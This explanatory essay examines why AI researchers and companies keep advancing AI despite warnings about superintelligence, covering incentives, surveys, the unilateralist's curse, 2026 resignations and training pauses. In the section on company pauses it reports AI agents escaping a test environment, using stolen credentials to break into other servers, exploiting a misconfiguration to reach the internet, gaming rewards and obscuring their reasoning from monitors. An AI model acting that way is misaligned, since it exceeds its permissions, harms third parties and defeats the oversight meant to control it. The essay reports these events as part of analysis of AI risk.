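A researcher can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous and still see no reason to stop working on something like speech recognition. Wei Dai's *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* opens with Stuart Armstrong's paraphrase of a typical AI researcher, who finds the danger fascinating and thinks the government should fund someone to look into it, but adds that fortunately "my own research has no chance of producing a super intelligent AGI". This is a critic's caricature, so it is not evidence of how common the attitude was.

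Dai partly blamed the phrase "AI risk" for this, because it suggests a sudden accident, like a physics experiment gone wrong. Researchers who picture the danger that way can think their work is fine as long as it is unlikely to destroy the Earth immediately, even if it brings superintelligence closer.

One participant in the discussion compared doing AI research to sneezing. A sneeze today could, through a long chain of effects on the weather, kill people months from now, but so could not sneezing, and it would be silly to spend your life trying not to sneeze. The comparison is fair for researchers who can't tell whether their work will help or harm. It is much less convincing for someone whose job is to make general-purpose AI more capable, because the direction of that effect is easy to foresee.

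Researchers who conclude that their work is harmful might switch to a safer topic within AI, but another participant pointed out that the field rewards impressive demonstrations. Anyone who avoids producing them will end up in a less prestigious job, with less influence over the best students of the next generation. The participant wanted researchers to have a "line of retreat", a way to act on their new beliefs that used their existing skills and didn't end their careers. Dai admitted to having missed this problem and called it hard.

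Leaving dangerous research is easier now, because the leading companies employ people to do safety research. Grace also suggests moving researchers and money from dangerous projects to other kinds of AI. She imagines a journal that would check results and record who found them first, but keep the details private. Scientists could then get credit for a discovery without helping everyone else build on it.

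### Private rewards and shared risks

Altman promised in his email that the technology would belong to the world but the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation". By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion. Bostrom told The New Yorker that even a 1% improvement to Amazon's book recommendation algorithm is worth a lot of money, which encourages people to make more improvements.

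The risk, by contrast, falls on everyone. Suppose that one researcher's work raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that the researcher values their own survival at $10 million. The added risk to their own life costs them the equivalent of $10, which almost any salary would outweigh. Across eight billion people, the same increase amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A researcher who understood the danger but considered only their own interests would therefore carry on.

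This reasoning is weaker for the head of a large laboratory, whose decisions could change the probability far more. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this. Leaders also have more to gain. She notes that building a dangerous AI could be good for those deciding whether to build it, if the harms are some way off and they care a lot about a chance of scientific success.

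### Disbelief

Many people who hear a warning won't believe it, and some of the people who could act on it are among the least likely to. The New Yorker observed in 2015 that people who say AI is not a problem tend to work in AI. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, thought it ridiculous to discuss the subject so early because AI was "eons away". Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, said that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, but by 2023 millions of people were using ChatGPT.

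The magazine's observation was a journalist's impression, and by 2022 it would have been an exaggeration. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. That shows concern, but it is far from a belief that friendly AI is impossible. In the illustrative two-laboratory game, anyone with an estimate that low would keep building.

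Some of the difference probably comes from who chooses the field. People who expect AI to cure diseases have more reason to join than people who expect it to end in disaster. Warnings can make this imbalance worse by persuading the most worried researchers to leave. The field will then be less worried on average, even though nobody has become more optimistic.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, one of them might still go ahead by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each of several parties can act without the others' consent. Each party estimates the action's net benefit, and some estimates will be too high. The average estimate may be accurate, but the action will go ahead if the most optimistic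 party thinks it worthwhile. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and released some, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose that ten laboratories could each build a superintelligence that would in fact be disastrous. Each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the project safe. The chance that all ten get it right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one proceeds is

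$$1-(1-p)^N = 1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Other values give these results:

| Each laboratory's chance of error | 1 laboratory | 5 laboratories | 10 laboratories | 20 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

With ten laboratories, a warning that halves each one's chance of error reduces the risk of disaster about as much as one that persuades five to leave the field permanently. Neither makes disaster unlikely. The problem may also grow with time. In *AGI Ruin*, which Grace quotes, Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If each developer has a 10% chance of error, going from one developer to six raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 47%.

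Real laboratories don't judge independently, because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff. They will often be right or wrong together, which lowers the chance that at least one of them goes wrong. If their judgements always matched, the chance of disaster would be 10% however many laboratories there were. But a laboratory founded by optimists may have an error rate much higher than 10%.

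Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should be less willing to act alone. A laboratory could imagine being the only one to think the project safe. Every other laboratory would then have considered the question and disagreed, which is a good reason for it to doubt its own conclusion. The laboratories could also vote and obey the result. In the example above, the chance that six or more of the ten would wrongly vote to proceed is only about one in 7,000.

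A vote doesn't help if one laboratory intends to ignore it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act also leaves out anyone who could have developed the ability but chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. In AI, that would exclude the researchers who had taken the warning most seriously. Another objection is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, and many AI founders would no doubt say they did the same. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

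### Which reasons would survive a proof?

If somebody published a sound proof that friendly superintelligence is impossible in principle, the "better us than them" argument would fail. It assumes that a careful builder is safer than a careless one, but both would end up with an unfriendly superintelligence. The fear of the wrong person controlling AI would also lose its basis. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", but Hassabis would need to control the AI to rule through it, and the proof would mean that he couldn't.

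Weaker impossibility claims wouldn't have this effect. If people merely can't prove in advance that an AI is friendly, a careful builder may still have much better odds than a careless one. Even if success is very unlikely, some people will want to race. Grace describes friends who argue that even a small chance of success puts the whole future at stake, if their side would use a superintelligence slightly better than the other side would.

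Hinton's excuse is more durable. If others are going to build superintelligence regardless, one researcher's decision to join them makes little difference, however deadly the result. But the excuse only removes a reason not to build, so a researcher who relies on it must also be getting something else out of the work. The excuse also becomes weaker if the proof convinces the other builders.

Researchers would still be curious, since an unfriendly superintelligence would be just as interesting to design as a friendly one. The proof might even make things worse, because people who enjoy hard problems would learn that the safety problem has no solution, while capability research still offers plenty of discoveries. Researchers with doubts about their work could also no longer move to safety research on superintelligence. Researchers in areas such as speech recognition could go on thinking their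 own work is harmless, because the proof is only about superintelligence.

Researchers would still benefit personally from continuing, because they would earn their salaries before the catastrophe and companies can make a lot of money from systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Disbelief would also persist, because a proof convinces only people who accept its assumptions. Experts can disagree about those for a long time, as they have over whether the halting problem has any useful implications for AI. Scientists also remember confident claims of impossibility that turned out to be wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's declaration that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, eight years before the Wright brothers flew.

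A proof would therefore remove the most respectable reason for building superintelligence but leave several motives in place. Losing that reason could still matter a great deal, because a company that can no longer say it is protecting the world from a more reckless rival has to defend its work as interesting or profitable, which governments and the public may find much less persuasive.

### Is it hopeless to try to stop?

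Grace thinks that people concerned about AI have been far too quick to assume that nobody can slow it down, often because they believe that somebody will inevitably develop any technology that is possible. She replies that people pursue very few of the technologies they could build. Her example is a machine that sprays excrement into its user's eyes, which engineers could easily build but nobody does. She argues that a superintelligence would belong in the same category if people understood that it would be terrible for whoever built it. Somebody might still build one by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to.

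People neglect or restrict even very valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that valuable technologies don't always arrive as fast as they could, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could stop AI. Penicillin was delayed by a lack of interest, whereas investors and governments are already very interested in AI.

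Grace also denies that stopping would take something like a world government. Almost everybody avoids eating sand without a treaty, because eating sand is bad for the person who does it. If building AI were clearly that bad for the builder, good information might be enough, though like Christiano's hope this depends on nearly everyone believing the warning. Her other examples don't require such wide belief. People avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street because it would seem weird, even if they find them more beautiful than modern ones. If AI research came to seem shameful, some researchers who had never accepted the arguments would leave it too. Stigma and regulation can therefore counteract curiosity and private reward in a way that a proof alone would not.

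Critics fear that this would backfire. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected them to make AI researchers see safety researchers as enemies. Grace replies that asking AI researchers for caution hardly betrays them, since they don't want to destroy the world either. Even if that is true, AI researchers may not see it that way.

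Another objection is that holding back would only postpone the end. Yudkowsky wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thinks even a year would be valuable, because eight billion people would live longer and could spend some of that time on the problem, and because politics and public opinion can change quickly. If friendly AI is impossible in principle, the extra year won't produce a solution, but people would still get to live it and might use it to agree on a longer halt.

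Grace is most bothered by the attitude of people who spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, then dismissed coordination as too ambitious. She writes that if Yudkowsky had approached technical safety with the same attitude in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

Believing that nobody can stop AI can also help make it true. Grace comes close to saying this when she warns that people cling to the idea of a race even when the incentives don't create one, and calls it "a mental shortcut that could really kill us". Altman's email shows how this can happen. He dismissed the possibility of stopping AI in a sentence, then proposed another project to build it. The same expectation can keep both sides racing in the two-laboratory game.

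Giving up the belief would not be enough by itself. Google was already working on AI in 2015 and would not have stopped if Altman had decided not to compete. Grace accepts that holding back makes little sense for someone who knows a rival has misunderstood the situation and is racing anyway. She recommends holding back while also talking to the rival, who may be racing only because they expect everyone else to.

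## What have AI researchers done after being warned?

The typical AI researcher takes the danger seriously but thinks catastrophe is unlikely. In 2026 more than a thousand people at the leading companies responded to the danger by publicly asking for a way to slow down together. A few resigned. The companies halted some of their training, mostly after their systems had broken into other people's computers.

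### What researchers believe

The 5–10% that Grace reported comes from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave 5% when asked about human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, and the median was again 5%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The two samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but a year of unusually prominent warnings doesn't seem to have changed the typical researcher's estimate.

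The median doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that question in 2023. The mean was three times the median because a minority gave much higher estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as serious as extinction.

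Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part, and those who did may be more or less worried than the rest. Self-selection can make a large difference. People who came to a public event at Harvard about AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it started, though they answered a slightly different question more than two years after the survey.

Both averages are well below the 40% needed to make mutual restraint stable in the two-laboratory game. But the threshold was only 10% for anyone who thought catastrophe was nine times as bad as winning was good. By that standard, between a third and a half of the researchers surveyed already saw enough danger to prefer a halt, if they could trust everyone else to halt too. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so many evidently don't weigh the outcomes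 that way.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, because AI that improves AI could make progress accelerate sharply. The academics were more sceptical of such an acceleration than the company researchers. So few interviews can't show how common the worry is across the field, but they show that people at the companies best placed to automate the work knew of the risk. A year later, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

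### Asking for a way to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that once AI automates AI research, AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. By early September, more than 1,300 people had signed.

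The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the statement. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that it was not a call to stop. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, and the statement did not require any of them to leave a job or cancel a project.

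Their reasoning closely matches the stag hunt. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers might need a way to coordinate. A private survey of the same people could not have established that common knowledge.

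It created only limited common knowledge, though. Each company now knows that many people at its rivals would like to be able to slow down, but in the stag hunt it would hold back only if it expected those rivals to do the same.

Signing also required little sacrifice. Employees of OpenAI or Anthropic who signed were agreeing with their employers, so the signatures are good evidence of what people believe but weak evidence of what they would give up. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The government that the signatories appealed to was also unenthusiastic. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

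In February, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train any model until it was sure its safeguards would be good enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The two positions are consistent in a stag hunt, but Anthropic abandoned a promise it could keep by itself before anyone had built the collective mechanism that might replace it.

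### Leaving, and agreeing but staying

Some researchers have left. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. AI was only one of several connected crises that worried him, so his resignation is an imperfect example of someone acting on a warning about AI.

Jacob Coxon is a much clearer example. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he announced on 8 September that he was leaving. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they thought no rival would be as responsible as they were. This is the argument Altman made in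 2015, repeated at a company whose founders had left OpenAI.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, because employees had to stay for six before they owned any, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Other researchers had resigned over safety before, particularly from Google, but after years of work and presumably with their shares secure. Someone who leaves at that point may simply be rich enough to stop working. Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, which would lose value if his warning worked, so he had another financial reason not to give it.

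The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* reported that he also urged researchers to think twice about their work and suggested that they use the moment "to call for different conditions". A researcher could do the latter by bargaining with an employer, which is much less visible from outside than resigning.

Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said employees were more concerned the more senior they were. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

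Hubinger and Marks do safety research, so it would be unfair to say they ignored a warning. If the problem is solvable, their leaving could make a catastrophe more likely. If it is unsolvable, they are helping a company work towards something that can't be made safe. But nobody in this exchange claimed to have shown that it is unsolvable. Hubinger said there was no plan yet, and Marks said researchers had only methods that "nudge" AI towards better behaviour. The episode is therefore weak evidence about Christiano's hope, which depended on a really good argument for impossibility.

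A month later, three more safety researchers left OpenAI, but unlike Coxon, they were fired. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported on 9 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three researchers feared that the firings had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If they were right, employees may now be more worried than their public statements suggest.

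Departures are a poor measure of how much a warning slows research. A company loses capacity only if it can't hire somebody as good, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, could afford to hire almost anyone. But a count of resignations also misses any student who reads Coxon's posts and chooses to study something else. Wei Dai wanted to reach people like that in 2012, and journalists wouldn't have noticed if he did.

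### Why a worried chief scientist kept going

Two days before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). It is the most detailed explanation of why someone with power over the research might accept much of the warning and still continue the research.

Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development over the next few years, and he thinks nobody is prepared for the consequences. He admits that existing safety methods have weaknesses. Developers can reward a model for behaving well in training, but it may behave differently in situations the training didn't cover. They can also start with a model that has picked up good values from human writing, but hard training towards difficult goals can teach it to bend those values. OpenAI's main check is to read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.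 Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can now do more without writing any reasoning down.

He concludes that no laboratory has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

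Yet OpenAI is concentrating its research on AI that improves itself, because Pachocki believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he isn't saying the research community should collectively choose to greatly accelerate the research. In terms of the two-laboratory game, he would prefer everyone to hold back but expects the others to build.

Pachocki has two further reasons, and the impossibility claim affects them differently. The first is that people will need much smarter models to protect computer systems and fight off dangerous AI, which he thinks is the strongest argument for training such models quickly. That argument works only if the defending AI is on our side. Evidence that friendly AI is impossible would undermine this argument for training a superintelligence, though weaker systems that people can control might still be useful.

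The other reason is that he expects to need AI to solve the safety problem. He doubts that researchers can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's first priority is therefore to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. Telling Pachocki that humans can't solve alignment in time might only strengthen the case for this plan, since it is a good reason to want a faster researcher. A critic of the plan would have to argue that no researcher, human or artificial, will find a solution, or that the automated researcher will become too dangerous before it finds one.

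Publicising the weaker claim may not slow AI down. The people running the laboratories have already heard that alignment is unsolved and that time is short, and at OpenAI this has become part of the case for automating research.

### What did the companies pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after somebody misconfigured a test and gave them internet access. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

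Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses in detail. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused again after one of its research models exploited a configuration error in September to get limited internet access.

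| Company | What it paused | Duration | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by project | Some work soon resumed under new controls, but many projects involving its Astra model were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
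| OpenAI, autumn | Training of its most capable models | Ended by 23 October | Training resumed without internet access |
| Anthropic, summer | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly for its own tests, longer for outside testers | Both kinds were running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic, summer | The riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still on hold |

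These pauses were partial and temporary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping. OpenAI announced on 18 August that its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold, but it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. These statements can both be true, because reinforcement learning is only one stage of training. The company released Astra on 3 September. When it resumed work in October, it also restored internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

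OpenAI said that the new security requirements had been very expensive and had delayed its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. A two-week pause is also long for a company that thinks a rival may be a few months behind. Kaplan had said in February that stopping alone would help no one, but by the end of August both companies had shown that they could stop part of their training for weeks without a treaty and without losing their competitive position.

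### Was it the argument or the accident?

Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success story for the letter. We can't tell from the dates, because the employees published it in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in and two days before Anthropic's disclosure. Nolan also reports that the incidents had helped prompt the letter.

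The companies' choice of what to pause suggests they were responding to recent incidents rather than to the signatories' argument. The signatories were worried about automated AI research, so if their argument had caused the pauses, the companies would probably have slowed that research. Instead they paused cybersecurity tests, training environments that might teach models to cheat, and work in which models could run code or reach the internet. These were close to the activities that had just gone wrong. The companies mostly resumed them after improving barriers and monitoring, which wouldn't address a worry about AI improving itself. OpenAI paused again in September after another security incident.

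The letter may have affected how the companies presented the pauses. Both wrote about "pacing", and Anthropic referred to the letter and called for a coordinated mechanism as soon as possible. The letter may also have made pausing less embarrassing, since each company had seen its rival endorse the idea.

One reason OpenAI gave was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which abilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI had decided beforehand that this level would matter, so a test result could trigger action without a philosophical argument or an accident. This is a promising way to turn a general warning into a decision, though a company can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic had done in February.

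Anthropic had also acted before its July incidents. In February it threw away three days of training after noticing that a model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that month, because its models had become an attractive target for attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing quickly. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. So developers sometimes act without waiting for a public disaster, and they seem to respond quickly when they can see a specific fault in their own systems and know roughly how to fix it.

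The impossibility claim gives them neither. It concerns a machine that nobody has built, and if the claim is true in principle, no barrier or monitoring system will ever meet the conditions for resuming work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions. Roon hoped that next time the companies would slow down before losing control of anything. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the companies would have to do that with a superintelligence, because nobody would survive the first serious incident to order a pause.

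## Have warnings sped AI up instead?

OpenAI might not exist if nobody had warned about superintelligence. In February 2023 Sam Altman, its chief executive, tweeted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes him as also saying that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

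Altman may have been partly teasing. TIME reported that he posted a selfie with Yudkowsky the same month, and the claim that Yudkowsky brought AI closer would probably annoy him after two decades of warning about it. Altman is a good source on why he started OpenAI, but a much less reliable one on whether AI arrived sooner as a result.

### How the companies began

Yudkowsky, now a pessimist about AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence to come sooner. He only later turned to making it friendly. The investor Peter Thiel funded the institute early on, according to the New Statesman (2025), but has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist".

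Hagey's *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped to connect the company with Thiel, who became its first funder. Thiel later talked to Altman about DeepMind's progress, and those conversations contributed to the idea of OpenAI. But it isn't clear that Yudkowsky's influence on DeepMind came from his warnings. An investor could learn from him that AGI was possible and would matter enormously, but could have learned the same from an enthusiast who gave no warnings.

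Fear played a much larger part at OpenAI. Elon Musk told a jury in April 2026 that the company exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist". Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Musk wanted an open-source nonprofit, which he saw as the opposite of Google. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported him saying that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. Fortune (2026) adds that he and Altman spent weeks discussing their fears before they founded OpenAI.

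Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, and his story makes him look good. However, the blogger Scott Alexander described the same fears within days of the company's launch. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) wrote that he knew several of the people involved had read Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence and were deeply worried. He was baffled that they had responded by starting an AI company.

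Musk put about $38 million into OpenAI, as Legum (2026) notes in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*. He also testified that he recruited the scientist Ilya Sutskever and that OpenAI relied on his contacts at Microsoft and Nvidia for computing power. If he was telling the truth, someone who feared AI supplied much of what the new company needed to build it.

Alexander explained the strategy with two imaginary developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so she will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing is slow, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. The hope was that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. OpenAI planned to publish its work so that no single company could control AI. Alexander feared that Dr. Amoral would download the published work and switch on the AI while Dr. Good was still testing.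 He thought the project looked like "an act of desperation" by people who saw that the race had already begun.

Anthropic repeated the pattern in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei played a role. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, many through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist, led a $580 million funding round for the company in April 2022.

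The same worries then slowed Anthropic down for a while. According to Singh's *Anthropic*, the company had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because some employees feared that a successful release would make other laboratories hurry. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the race started anyway. Two years later, Amodei said of the decision to wait, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." Perhaps it was, but it delayed the race by only a few months, and Anthropic went on to become one of the leading competitors.

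Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

### Why a warning can attract people

In his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, Bostrom called the general problem an attention hazard, which arises when drawing attention to an especially potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is no secret. He gives the example of someone who wants to do harm but has far too many possible weapons to investigate. If everybody is publicly worrying about viruses, that person knows to investigate viruses.

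Warnings about AI usually attract the attention of people who mean well. AI could end the world only if it were extraordinarily powerful, so anyone who believes the warning also learns that AI might cure diseases or make its owner very rich. If Google seems likely to build such an AI first, that person has a reason to hurry.

In the two-laboratory game, a laboratory can become more frightened and still build. Suppose it puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the value of the prize at 100, and gets 60 if neither side builds. If its rival refrains, building is worth 70, so it prefers to build. A warning that raises its estimate of the risk to 50% lowers the value of building to 50, so it prefers to refrain. But if the warning also convinces it that the prize is worth 150, building is worth 75, and it still prefers to build.

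This hazard is greatest while few people have heard of the technology. In 2010 a single conversation could direct an investor towards a field that almost nobody was funding. Today investors can read AI companies' accounts, so they learn little new about how valuable AI could be from another warning about superintelligence. Governments may be an exception, because a state that has thought of AI mainly as a commercial product could start to see it as a weapon.

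### Is doom good advertising?

A more cynical version of this argument is that AI companies warn of catastrophe because such warnings make their products sound impressive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed in 2024 that people who expect AI to destroy us and people who expect it to save us agree that it is unimaginably powerful. Scott Rosenberg, an editor at Axios, called this a self-serving view that puts their own work at the centre of the universe. Within a fortnight in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

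By autumn this had become a joke. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) describes a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which an actor playing Amodei ends an interview with "I urge you to urge me to stop." A protester later put the line on a sign outside Anthropic's headquarters.

The MisAnthropic Statement of 18 November 2026 accuses Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). People with such different views can't all mean the same thing by the accusation. A sceptic thinks the company exaggerates the danger, while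 the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it.

Anthropic replies that it wants a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety too. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, is unconvinced. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

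Many of the people who warn about AI also have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger long before anyone could buy a chatbot, and Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to speak out. Even when a warning is profitable, it can still be true, just as fire is a real danger even though fire alarm companies profit from the fear of it.

The criticism is most convincing when someone uses the danger as a reason to trust a particular company. That sales pitch works only if a careful company can avoid the danger. A laboratory would struggle to attract customers by announcing that nobody, including itself, can ever make superintelligence safe.

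### What happened after the 2023 pause letter?

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory in an open letter to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so the company was probably keeping to its own schedule.

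Musk signed the letter, which came out about two weeks after he had registered a new AI company, xAI. He launched the company that July. In 2026 he argued in court that AI could be stopped from "killing us all" only if nobody out for profit controlled it, then acknowledged that xAI was for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His signature is weak evidence of whether the warning restrained him, because a pause by the leading developers would also have helped a newcomer catch up.

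Investors weren't deterred either. Three days after the six months ended, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and by February 2024 Anthropic had raised $7.3 billion in all. Meanwhile, Amodei was putting the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 25%.

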